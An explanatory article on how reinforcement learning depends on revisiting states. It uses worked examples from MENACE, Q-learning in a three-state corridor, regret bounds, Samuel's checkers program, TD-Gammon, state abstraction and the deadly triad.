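# The repeatable-state assumption in reinforcement learning

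## How reinforcement learning uses repeated states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) say it differs from supervised learning mainly in that the agent, after acting, finds out its immediate reward and next state but not which action would have been best in the long run. The agent has to work that out by comparing what followed one action with what followed another, and the comparison is fair only if both actions started from the same state. The basic algorithms therefore rely on a repeatable-state assumption, which is that the agent meets the same state, or one that is the same in every way that matters, often enough to compare actions there. The phrase is a descriptive label for several related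 assumptions, not an established term.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and uses it to choose an action. The environment then produces a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the agent returns to a state and takes the same action, each possible reward and next state is therefore as likely as it was before.

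A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a choice. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected return from it, and the value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action there. Some tasks continue indefinitely, but many come in episodes, which are single attempts that run from a starting state to an end point. After each episode, an outside intervention called a reset puts the environment back at the start.

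Kaelbling and colleagues use a short imaginary exchange to show that the same action can turn out differently on different occasions. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units and lands in state 15. One move later it is back in state 65. It takes action 2 again, but receives 5 units and lands in state 44. They don't comment on the return to state 65, but without it the agent would have two unrelated numbers and could not tell that action 2 has variable results.

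### A table made of matchboxes

One of the earliest learners of this kind was MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which had no electronics. Michie (1963) describes it in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. It played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. Each matchbox stood for one position that the opening player could face. Michie counted 287 of them, though the Chalkdust magazine article *Menace* gives 304 boxes. Either figure is small because Michie treated rotations and reflections of a position as the same position. This is a state abstraction, a mapping that treats several distinct states as one, so experience with one corner of the board applies to all four.

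Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. To choose a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook and tilted it, and played the move shown by the first bead to reach the front. MENACE learned through changes the operator made after each game to the boxes used in it. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from each box. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each box, and after a win, three.

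The opening box started with four beads in each of three colours, one colour for each first move that is distinct under symmetry (corner, edge or centre). A loss cut the chance of repeating the same first move from 4 in 12 to 3 in 11, while a win raised it to 7 in 15. Boxes for later positions held fewer beads of each colour, down to one at the machine's fourth move, where a single loss removed a move permanently. Michie intended this because he thought the last choice before a defeat probably deserved most of the blame.

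Adding or removing a bead has no effect until the same position comes up in another game. Michie wrote that an unsuccessful move becomes less probable "when any of these positions recur in future play". A computer scientist would call the boxes a lookup table, with one row for each state and a separate entry in that row for each action. Michie also said that the scheme works only if the positions are few enough to list individually.

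How often positions repeat also depends on the opponent. Michie had the machine simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer, at about a game a second, and reports that learning was enormously harder against a random opponent than against an expert, although the rules and the 287 positions were the same. An expert steers the game down a few lines of play, so the same boxes come up again and again, whereas a random opponent spreads play over the whole game tree and each box comes up less often.

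### Why one visit is not enough

The beads are a rough tally of results. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* describes a cleaner method, which estimates the value of a state under a given policy by averaging the returns that followed visits to it. If the learner counts only the first visit in each episode, every return is an independent sample with the same expected value, and the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of returns.

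Precise estimates take many returns, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Suppose an episode ends in a win worth +1 or a loss worth −1, with roughly even chances. A single return then misses the true value by about 1, so it is nearly useless as an estimate. Averaging a hundred returns reduces the typical error to about 0.1, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to about 0.01. If two actions differ in value by 0.05, the better one is hard to identify after a hundred tries of each, because the typical error in the estimated difference is about 0.14. After ten thousand tries of each, that error falls to about 0.014, which is small enough to identify the better action reliably.

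*Monte Carlo Methods* uses blackjack as an example. The player's state is the current sum (12 to 21), the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11, which makes 200 states. The chapter evaluates one fixed policy (stop on 20 or 21, otherwise take a card) by playing many games and averaging the results. The estimates are very good after 500,000 games, but before then they are rougher for hands with a usable ace, because those hands are less common. The state can be this small because the example assumes an infinite deck, so the cards already dealt give no information about those to come. A card counter at a real table would need a much longer description of the state, and any exact state would come up far less often.

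To estimate the value of every action in a state, a learner has to try every action there. A policy that always takes the same action in a state produces returns only for that action, so the estimates for the other actions never improve. The chapter's simplest remedy is "exploring starts", which begins episodes at randomly chosen state-action pairs and gives every pair some chance of being chosen. This requires a reset that can start the learner from any pair, and the chapter acknowledges that a learner in an actual environment can't count on that. The usual alternative is to keep some randomness in the policy so that the learner tries every action now and then.

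### Q-learning in a three-state corridor

Averaging complete returns means waiting for the end of each episode. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, updates its estimates after every step. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes one change:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (largest Q entry for s′) ]

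The term in brackets is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state in the current table. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate. If α is 1 on the first visit to a state-action pair, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, the entry is the average of all the estimates so far. Humphrys explains that each pair has its own rate so that the latest sample counts for a lot when the agent has few samples of that pair and hardly at all when it has many.

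In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of three states, and its only action is to walk forward. Leaving state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and a reset returns the agent to state 1. Every value estimate starts at zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the step size stays at 0.5.

| After pass | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
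| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the steps out of states 1 and 2 bring no reward and lead to states whose entries are still zero, so the entries for states 1 and 2 don't change. Only the step out of state 3 brings a reward, and the entry for state 3 moves halfway from 0 to 1. On the second pass, the step from state 2 leads to state 3, whose entry is now 0.5. The new estimate for state 2 is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its entry moves halfway there, to 0.225. The entry for state 1 doesn't change until the third pass. The effect of the reward spreads back one state per pass, and it does so only because each pass uses entries updated on an earlier pass.

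Suppose state 1 also has a side door that gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and ends the episode. Walking on is the better choice, since it is worth 0.81. But after five passes the entry for walking on is only about 0.41, so an agent that had learned the door's value correctly and stopped learning at that point would take the door. The sixth pass raises the entry to 0.53. The agent therefore needs six passes to rank two actions correctly, even though the environment has only three states and no randomness.

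### The same corridor with a clock

Suppose the designer adds a clock reading to the state, and the clock does not reset between episodes. On its first pass, the agent visits "state 1 at time 0", "state 2 at time 1" and "state 3 at time 2". The second pass begins at "state 1 at time 3", which has its own entry in the table, and that entry is zero.

After a thousand passes, the table has three thousand entries. The thousand entries for position 3 hold the value 0.5, and the other two thousand hold zero. The agent never uses any of them again. When it updates "state 2 at time 4", it looks ahead to "state 3 at time 5", which still holds zero because the agent hasn't left that state yet. The same thing happens on every pass, so the reward never raises the value of position 2, and the agent is no better prepared to choose between the door and the corridor than it was at the start.

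The clock doesn't violate the Markov property. The longer description still contains everything that bears on what happens next, and a designer who wanted to be on the safe side might well include it. The trouble is that every extra detail in the state makes an exact match rarer, and a detail that never repeats rules out exact matches altogether. (A clock that restarted with each episode would do no harm here, because the agent would always reach position 2 at time 1.)

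A person sees at once that the time is irrelevant, but a learner using a lookup table can't discover this because nothing in the table connects one row with another. Allen (2019), in the lecture slides *Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same criticism using a grid of objects of two types, A and B. A basic learner may discover that going right is best in one layout because type A objects are worth more, but this doesn't help it in a nearly identical layout.

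### What the convergence theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table ends up correct under certain conditions. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, every entry converges with probability 1 to the value of its action under the best possible policy, provided that the learning rates for each state-action pair satisfy two requirements. They must add up to infinity, so that no starting guess is too wrong to correct, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise eventually dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies. (The fixed 0.5 of the corridor fails the requirement on squares, which does no harm where nothing is random.)

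Since no single learning rate exceeds 1, the rates for a state-action pair can add up to infinity only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition in the theorem and grant that it may look strong. They argue that, when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. If the agent has tried an action only a finite number of times, the outcome may have been unlucky every time.

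Their proof uses an imaginary card game, which also explains what goes wrong in the corridor with the clock. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of experience. The player stacks the cards in order, with the oldest at the bottom, and puts a final card with the initial guesses beneath them. To play action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward and moves to the next state written on the card, continuing with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom card, the player collects the initial guess and the game ends.

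Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table always holds the optimal values of this card game. In the corridor after three passes, for instance, a search from state 3 gets up to three coin flips and collects the reward of 1 if any of them comes up heads. The probability of that is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which is the value in the table. Watkins and Dayan also show that the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment as matching cards accumulate. With a running clock, matching cards don't accumulate. An agent that arrives at a new reading searches the whole deck, finds no card for its state, and is left with the initial value of zero.

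To supply the infinitely many tries, a set of lecture notes also titled *Q-Learning* has the agent explore so that every state-action pair takes up some positive share of its time over a long run. According to the notes, the theorem implicitly assumes finitely many states and actions. It also covers only lookup tables. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning might not converge with other representations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still lists the belief that the guarantee for tables carries over to neural networks as a standard pitfall.

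### How much a learner must lose on the way

A guarantee about performance in the limit of infinite time does not bound how badly the agent does in the meantime. Kaelbling and colleagues call such results reassuring but "useless in practical terms" and prefer to measure regret, which is the reward a learner forgoes compared with following a reference policy from the start. Here the reference is the best policy. A large theoretical literature studies regret for an agent that learns in one continuous run. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (Talebi and Maillard, 2018) describes this setting as a single stream of observations that starts from an initial state and is never reset.

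When an agent has only a single life, its learning depends heavily on how long it takes to return to earlier states. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the diameter of the MDP. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. If leaving state 3 of the corridor takes the agent straight back to state 1, the diameter is 2. Without that way back, the diameter is infinite, because no policy leads from state 3 to state 1. Including a running clock in the state also makes it infinite.

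Jaksch and colleagues then prove a limit on all learning algorithms. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. For any algorithm there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least

0.015 × √(D × S × A × T)

The theorem applies when the number of states S and the number of actions A are both at least ten, the diameter D is at least 20 times the base-A logarithm of S, and the run lasts at least D × S × A steps.

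The formula follows roughly from the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among N slot machines and returns to the same state after every pull. The unavoidable regret after n pulls grows as √(N × n). In an MDP, each of the S × A state-action pairs resembles a machine. But a bad choice can land the agent in a poor region that takes up to D steps to leave, so T steps allow only about T/D separate experiments, each with D steps' worth of reward at stake. Multiplying D by √(S × A × T/D) gives √(D × S × A × T).

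This lower bound on regret is low in a small environment. With 100 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 100 and a million steps, it is about 4,700 units of reward, or under 0.5% of the maximum possible. After 100 million steps, it is about 0.05% of the maximum. Regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the loss per step can go to zero, which is what learning means in this literature.

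The guarantees for what an algorithm can achieve are much weaker in practice than their formulas suggest. Jaksch and colleagues' own algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often it has tried each action in each state, assumes the most favourable MDP consistent with those counts, and follows the best policy for it. They prove that its regret grows no faster than D × S × √(A × T), apart from a constant and a logarithm. For the same 100-state world, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step, with 95 percent confidence, only after about 10¹⁶ steps. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) matches the lower bound up to logarithms, but its conditions require more than 10⁹⁰ steps in this world. These figures reflect the proof techniques more than the difficulty of learning in a hundred states, but the proofs still rely on every state recurring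 an enormous number of times.

The condition T ≥ D × S × A requires a run at least as long as an agent would need to try every state-action pair once, if each trip took D steps. With 10²⁰ states, ten actions and a diameter of 1,000, that is 10²⁴ steps, or some thirty million years at a billion steps per second. For any shorter run, the lower bound doesn't apply, and the upper bounds exceed T, so they guarantee only that the learner will lose no more than all the available reward. Much smaller problems are also difficult. Allen puts the state count for a spaceship in the video game Xpilot, on a modest map and with ten possible speeds, at about 32 billion. A learner needs more than one visit to each state, and even one visit to each, at one per second, would take a thousand years.

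If the learner can be permanently shut out of some states, the diameter is infinite, so the condition on T can't hold for any finite run and the upper bound is infinite, whatever the size of the world. Jaksch and colleagues say that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound against the optimal policy, because exploration may lead the learner somewhere bad, and it has to be able to get out. It can't do so if it enters a trap, a state or set of states that permanently bars it from good outcomes. Later work has sharpened the bounds without dropping the assumption. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, and also assumes a finite diameter.

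Learning can still be possible in a large world. The lower bound concerns the worst MDP of a given size, where experience in one state carries no information about any other, and real problems usually have more structure. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) repeats the lower bound, then shows that the dependence on the size of the state space disappears for systems such as queues, whose state can only go up or down by one at a time.

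### Three ways for a state to come back

"Repeatable" has had three meanings so far. A learner can return to a state during one continuous run, someone can reset the learner to a state, or the learner can reach a new state that shares features with an earlier one. A problem may allow any one of these without the others, and the results above depend on different ones.

Regret bounds rely on assumptions about whether the agent can revisit states. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. For a finite MDP, this is the same as having a finite diameter. Ergodicity is a stronger condition. In general, a process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over many separate runs. Theorists who call an MDP ergodic usually mean, as Jaksch and colleagues do, that every policy will reach every state after enough steps, which ensures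 that the two averages are equal whatever the agent does. A house with two rooms and an open door is communicating, since the agent can always walk back, but it isn't ergodic, because a policy of staying put never reaches the other room. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes ergodicity as the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake, and doubts that it holds in the real world.

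Returning to a state is useful for learning if actions there still have the same probable effects. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that these probabilities stay fixed. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may be disappointing, since changing environments are one reason to build learning systems. Jaksch and colleagues allow the MDP to change a limited number of times and restart their algorithm on a fixed schedule. Their regret bound then grows as the cube root of the number of stable periods times T to the power two-thirds, where T is the number of steps. If changes occur at a steady rate, both the number of periods and the bound grow in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees any learning.

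Resets can return an agent to states it couldn't otherwise get back to. Watkins and Dayan note that the convergence theorem doesn't require each step to begin in the state where the last one ended. The proof would still hold if someone moved the agent after every step, as long as every state-action pair kept coming up. Resets also limit the damage from a mistake. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) extends the lower bound to tasks with episodes of a fixed length H, where H replaces the diameter, because the agent leaves any bad state within H steps. If the rules can change from one step of the episode to the next, the agent has more to learn, and the lower bound rises from √(HT) to H√T for a given number of states and actions. A robot that drives off a cliff can't be reset like this, but an agent that loses an Atari game returns to the start and so, as Leike points out, has little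 reason to be careful.

A feature is any measurable property that many states can share, such as position in the corridor with the clock. No state in that corridor ever recurs, but the learner reaches position 2 on every pass. If it based its estimates on position and ignored the time, it would need only the three-row table again. Learning through features allowed programs to play games with far too many positions to list. Whether this works depends on having the right features. Michie himself decided that his machine should treat a rotated board as the same board.

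The methods described so far estimate values. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast them with methods that search directly among behaviours for one that performs well, and Bista's textbook devotes a part to the modern descendants of that idea, policy-gradient methods. These describe the policy by adjustable numbers, run it for an episode, and then change the numbers to make the actions it took more likely if the return was high and less likely if it was low. The simplest version keeps no table of states and never needs to look up a state.

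In the corridor with the side door, the policy could be a single number, the probability of walking on from position 1. Over a few hundred episodes, the agent sometimes takes the door and gets 0.5, and sometimes walks on and gets a discounted return of 0.81. The updates raise the probability, and a running clock makes no difference because the same number applies at every reading. If the policy had a separate number for each clock reading, it would fail as the table did, because each number would be used only once. The method also still needs many episodes from the same starting point, because a single return is still noisy and a return of 0.5 is poor only in comparison with the 0.81 from other episodes.

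## Checkers and backgammon: valuing positions never seen before

Checkers (draughts) has far too many positions to give each one a matchbox. Samuel (1959) tried two ways of learning the game on an IBM 704 computer in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, four years before Michie described MENACE. One stored individual positions, much as MENACE did, while the other learned how much weight to give to general properties of a board, without storing any positions. They allow a fairly direct comparison between learning from repeated states and learning from repeated features.

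Both versions chose moves by looking ahead. The program generated its own possible moves, the replies to them and so on, usually at least three moves deep, and scored the position at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest-scoring option on its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest. The result was the "backed-up" score of the current position.

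In what Samuel called rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play along with their backed-up scores. If a three-move search in a later game ended at a saved position, the saved score already took account of three further moves, so the search in effect went six moves deep. To make positions match more often, Samuel rewrote each one as if Black were about to move, which nearly halved the number to store. The program increased the age of every saved position as play went on, halved it each time the position was used, and deleted the position when its age reached a limit, so it tended to keep positions that recurred.

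After the program had played against itself and people, and gone through games from books, its memory tape held about 53,000 positions, and Samuel rated the program a rather better-than-average novice. It opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. One would expect this, because every game begins from the same position and endings have few pieces, whereas middle-game positions are so varied that a saved one seldom comes up again. Samuel estimated from how often the program used its saved positions that it would need at least twenty times as many, or about a million, to improve its middle game significantly.

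The second version scored a board by adding up 16 numerical terms, each multiplied by a weight. It drew these terms from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and it also used piece advantage, whose weight he fixed. After each of its moves, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the backed-up score of the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had presumably been too low, so terms that had raised it needed more weight and terms that had lowered it needed less. The program replaced terms that repeatedly proved unimportant with others from the list.

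After 28 games, the generalising program was approaching what people described as better-than-average play. Only about 20 moves per game changed the scoring, so this took roughly 560 adjustments. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. The program's strengths were nearly the reverse of the rote learner's, with a good middle game and weak openings. It still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending that requires a particular technique. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most with specialised techniques and long-delayed results, and that generalisation helps most when there are very many possible arrangements and the consequences come soon.

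Samuel also noticed a danger in adjusting one position's score to match another's. A program could make its scores agree by giving every position the same score, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by keeping the weight of piece advantage constant, which tied the scores to something that matters in the game. Modern methods tie them to rewards instead.

### One game and a position that never occurred

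The modern form of Samuel's scoring rule is a linear value function. Each state s has features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, which are numbers, and the estimated value is their weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁ × x₁(s) + w₂ × x₂(s) + … + wₙ × xₙ(s)

After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the temporal-difference (TD) method computes an error δ and moves every weight in proportion to its feature:

δ = r + γ × v(s′) − v(s)

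new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × δ × xᵢ(s)

As in Q-learning, α is the step size. The lookup table is a special case, with one feature for each state that equals 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The textbook section *RL with Generalization* applies the same update to action values, using features of the state and action together, such as whether a move would probably take the agent into a wall.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track of 24 places, called points. A single checker on a point is a blot, which the opponent can hit and send back to the start. A player with two or more checkers on a point has made that point, and the opponent can't land there. Suppose a learner values positions using only two features, the number of its own blots and the number of points it has made. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, there is no discounting, α is 0.1, and both weights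 start at zero.

In the first game, the weights don't change until the last step, because every estimate is still zero. The learner's last position has two blots and one made point, and it loses. The estimate for that position was 0 and the result is −1, so δ is −1. The weight for blots becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the weight for made points becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1. These weights also change the estimate for a position with one blot and two made points, which has never occurred, from 0 to 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4.

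The weight of −0.1 for made points is too low, since they usually help. In the second game, the learner wins, and its last position has no blots and three made points. The estimate for this position was −0.3, so δ is 1.3. The weight for made points rises by 0.1 × 1.3 × 3 = 0.39, to 0.29, and the weight for blots stays at −0.2. The position with one blot and two made points still hasn't occurred, but its estimate is now −0.2 + 0.58 = 0.38.

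In both games, the learner relies on features that recur across different positions, and it learns a weight for each one. A table would average the results that followed one exact position, while the weight for made points in backgammon roughly averages the results of every position that contains one. It takes thousands of results to average out the luck of the dice, as it did for the blackjack hands, but made points turn up in nearly every game, so a learner can collect those results without ever seeing the same position twice.

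The samples behind a weight are harder to interpret than those behind a table entry, because they come from positions that differ in other ways. The first game lowered the weight for made points only because one happened to be on the board. More games correct this only if the numbers of blots and made points vary separately. If every position had exactly twice as many blots as made points, no number of games could show which feature was causing the losses.

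Sharing weights also means that learning about one state can worsen the estimate for another. *RL with Generalization* points out that a learner with a table can improve its choice in one state without making any other state worse, but a learner that generalises has no such guarantee. It may settle on a suboptimal policy, or overwrite what it learned about a region it hasn't visited for a while.

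### Learning backgammon from 200,000 games

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used the same idea with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, too many to store a value for each. Deep search is also impractical, since there are 21 distinct rolls of two dice and about 20 legal ways to play each.

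The simplest version took the raw board as 198 numbers. For each point and each colour, one input signalled a single checker (a blot) and another signalled two or more (a made point), so the network had these features from the start. The inputs fed 40 hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum and squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. The output units did the same with the hidden units' results to estimate each side's chances of winning a normal game or a gammon, which counts double. Training also adjusted the weights into the hidden units, so the network could form its own features from the raw board.

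The network chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one that led to the position with the best estimate for the side moving. After each move, the program changed its weights w according to the rule

change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × [ the sum, over positions k = 1 to t, of λᵗ⁻ᵏ × the gradient of Yₖ ]

Yₜ is the estimate for the position at step t, and at the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate. The gradient measures how much an estimate would change if each weight changed slightly. For a linear function, the gradient is the list of feature values, so with λ at 0 the rule is the same as the update above, without discounting. With larger values of λ, the correction also applies to earlier positions in the game, with less effect on the more distant ones.

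The network started with random weights, so its early games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. But within a few thousand games it had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own exposed and make points. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and had hand-designed features. At 60 positions a game, 200,000 games contain 12 million positions, or about one in every eight trillion possible positions. Almost every middle-game position the network evaluated was therefore new to it.

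Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs, and the combination beat every earlier program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Kit Woolsey, then among the highest-rated players in the world, thought the program judged positions far better than he did. Its play also changed how experts play some opening rolls. To settle which play is better, analysts use rollouts, in which a computer plays one position to the end thousands of times with different dice. Because a rollout resets the game to exactly the same state each time, analysts can use it to check a value the network inferred from features.

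The network's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, and the differences between moves in master play are often smaller than that. Tesauro explains that the network could still rank moves correctly because the errors largely cancel. The candidate moves all start from the same position and lead to similar ones, so the estimates for them tend to be off by about the same amount. Generalising from shared features therefore worked better for comparing moves than for measuring how good a position was.

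The network first learned what a weighted sum of the raw inputs can express, such as that blots are bad. Tesauro found that this alone made it play better than a typical human beginner. But a weighted sum gives each feature the same weight in every position, whereas holding the 7 point is useful early in the game and a liability once the player's other checkers are home. Recognising the difference requires a combined feature, such as "holds the 7 point with checkers still to bring home". This feature fits the game better but comes up less often, so the learner has fewer results from which to estimate its weight. If a designer keeps adding detail in this way, each feature eventually describes a single position, and the learner has to estimate a separate value for every position, as it would with a table.

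### When two states can count as one

Merging states, as Michie did with rotated boards, is a more drastic way of sharing experience. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says a good abstraction should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and make learning or planning faster.

Under the strictest common test, two states may share a group only if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group. The groups then form a smaller MDP that behaves like the original for any policy that acts the same way in every state of a group. Michie's rotated boards pass this test. The different clock readings at one position in the previous section's corridor also pass, which is why deleting the clock does no harm.

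A looser test merges two states if each action has the same optimal value in both, meaning the same expected return when the agent plays optimally afterwards. Suppose an action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while in another state it gives no reward but leads to a state with value 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's value is 0.9 in both states. Merging states this way preserves the choice of best action, but the agent can no longer predict the next reward from the merged state. If the later reward changed, the action's value would change in the second state but not the first, and the agent would have to separate them again.

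Merging states that call for different actions is called aliasing. Suppose two rooms look identical to a learner, and each has a left and a right button. In the first room, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second room, the reverse is true. If 70 percent of visits are to the first room, the learner's averages approach 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. It then always presses left and gets an average reward of 0.7 per visit, when it could get 1 by telling the rooms apart. The merged state recurs often, but more visits only make the averages more precise and don't improve the learner's choice in the second room.

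Exact tests are often too strict to be of use. The corridor's three positions all have different values, so neither test would merge them, although walking forward is the right action in all three. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the cost of merging states that match only approximately. Let the merged model misstate rewards by some average amount and the probabilities of reaching each group by another. The return an agent loses by following the best policy for the merged model is then at most

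1/(1 − γ) × the sum of [ reward error + (γ/2) × transition error × Vmax ]

where Vmax is the largest possible value. The sum has two terms. One averages the errors over the states and actions that the truly optimal policy visits, and the other over those that the merged model's policy visits. The result requires a finite number of groups, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. It also assumes that the agent has found the best policy for the merged model, so it leaves out any error from having too little data.

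If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and all the errors are 0.01, the bound is 1.1 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, small mismatches can add up over the longer horizon, and the same errors give a bound of 101 out of a possible 100, which guarantees nothing. The bound still improves on earlier ones, which grew with the number of states and counted the worst error anywhere. A bad merger adds little to this bound if neither policy visits the merged states, though a designer can't easily know in advance where the optimal policy will go.

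### Training near the goal and starting far from it

In a May 2026 paper, Mustakim and Lehnert mainly wanted to know whether an agent trained on small tasks can handle larger ones. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold, played on an endless grid. The agent never sees its position. After each move it learns only whether it moved closer to the goal (warm) or farther away (cold). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much farther out in the tests, in one case 50 steps away, at places it has never been.

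The agent's abstract state is its last few moves and the feedback on them. Mustakim and Lehnert varied how many of these steps the state included. For each history that could arise in training, they counted how often each move was the right one, and the agent chose moves in proportion to those counts. When a test produced a history with no counts, the agent moved at random.

The agent made many more mistakes when it kept one or two steps of history than when it kept four, because such a short history often doesn't show which way the goal lies. Its performance also got worse when it kept more than four. It still made few mistakes with the histories it could look up, but more and more of the histories it met in the tests had never come up in training. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight (four moves, two kinds of feedback), and a long history comes close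 to identifying an exact location. The agent with a longer memory therefore failed for the same reason as the learner with the running clock.

The second example is a corridor with a sign at the start that points left or right towards the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign needs three abstract states, one for each direction and one for the goal, and it finds the goal from any distance. An agent that keeps its whole history soon does no better than chance as the corridors get longer, because it has never seen histories that long. Good abstraction doesn't fully replace experience, since an agent trained with only one of the signs would not have learned what to do on seeing the other.

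Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that robust generalisation may come from using fewer abstract states rather than larger models. Two small navigation puzzles are thin support for such a broad idea. They chose the form of the abstraction themselves for both puzzles, and worked out the policy for the hot and cold puzzle by listing every case, so no agent had to learn by trial and error which parts of its history to keep. They leave that problem to future work.

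### Estimates that grow without limit

Even with suitable features, a learner can go wrong because of how it updates its weights. TD methods bootstrap, meaning they correct one estimate towards another. This works reliably in a table, and under suitable conditions it also works for a linear function if the learner evaluates the policy it is following. It can fail when the data are off-policy, meaning they come from a different policy. Bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (estimating values with shared weights) are together called the deadly triad.

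Lecture slides by Hanna illustrate this with a single weight w. One state has a feature value of 1, so its estimate is w, and the next has a feature value of 2, so its estimate is 2w. Moving from the first to the second gives no reward. Suppose no reward follows later either, so the correct value of both states is zero. Let w start at 10, with γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1. The estimates are then 10 for the first state and 20 for the second, so the update raises w by 0.1 × (19.8 − 10), to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate, to 21.96, which makes the next update larger. Each repetition multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 repetitions w is about 115,000.

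The first state can recur any number of times here, and each recurrence makes the estimate worse. Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this. If the values were stored in a table, the first entry would rise towards 19.8 and stay there until the second entry was corrected. A learner that used complete returns would get only zeros and lower w. An agent learning from its own policy would also have to update the second state. If the episode ended there without reward, that update would cut w by 40 percent, more than cancelling the 9.8 percent rise. Off-policy data can include the first step repeatedly without the second.

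TD-Gammon learned from games played by the same policy it was evaluating, so it had only two of the three ingredients. Q-learning with shared weights can have all three, because it estimates the value of the best policy while following a more exploratory one. Hanna notes that the simplest off-policy methods, including Q-learning, generally lack any proof of convergence or even stability, though they may behave well if the two policies are similar. Newer algorithms called gradient TD methods have convergence guarantees but are more complex.

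### Good features and a billion endings

Stable updates don't guarantee fast learning either. Even if the true values are a weighted sum of, say, 9,000 known features, so that the learner has only 9,000 numbers to find, it can still need more than a modest amount of data. A simple game shows why.

In a game where the player makes 30 choices between left and right, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible endings. One gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Each position has a list of 9,000 feature values, chosen so that the lists for different positions point in nearly perpendicular directions. Random lists will do, because with this many features a billion of them can fit without any two overlapping by more than a tenth. For each move number, some set of weights gives a value of 1 to the position on the winning path and a value within 0.1 of zero to every other position. The true values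 are therefore nearly linear in known features. A learner who doesn't know the winning path must still try about half a billion endings on average, because each losing ending gives the same reward and rules out only itself.

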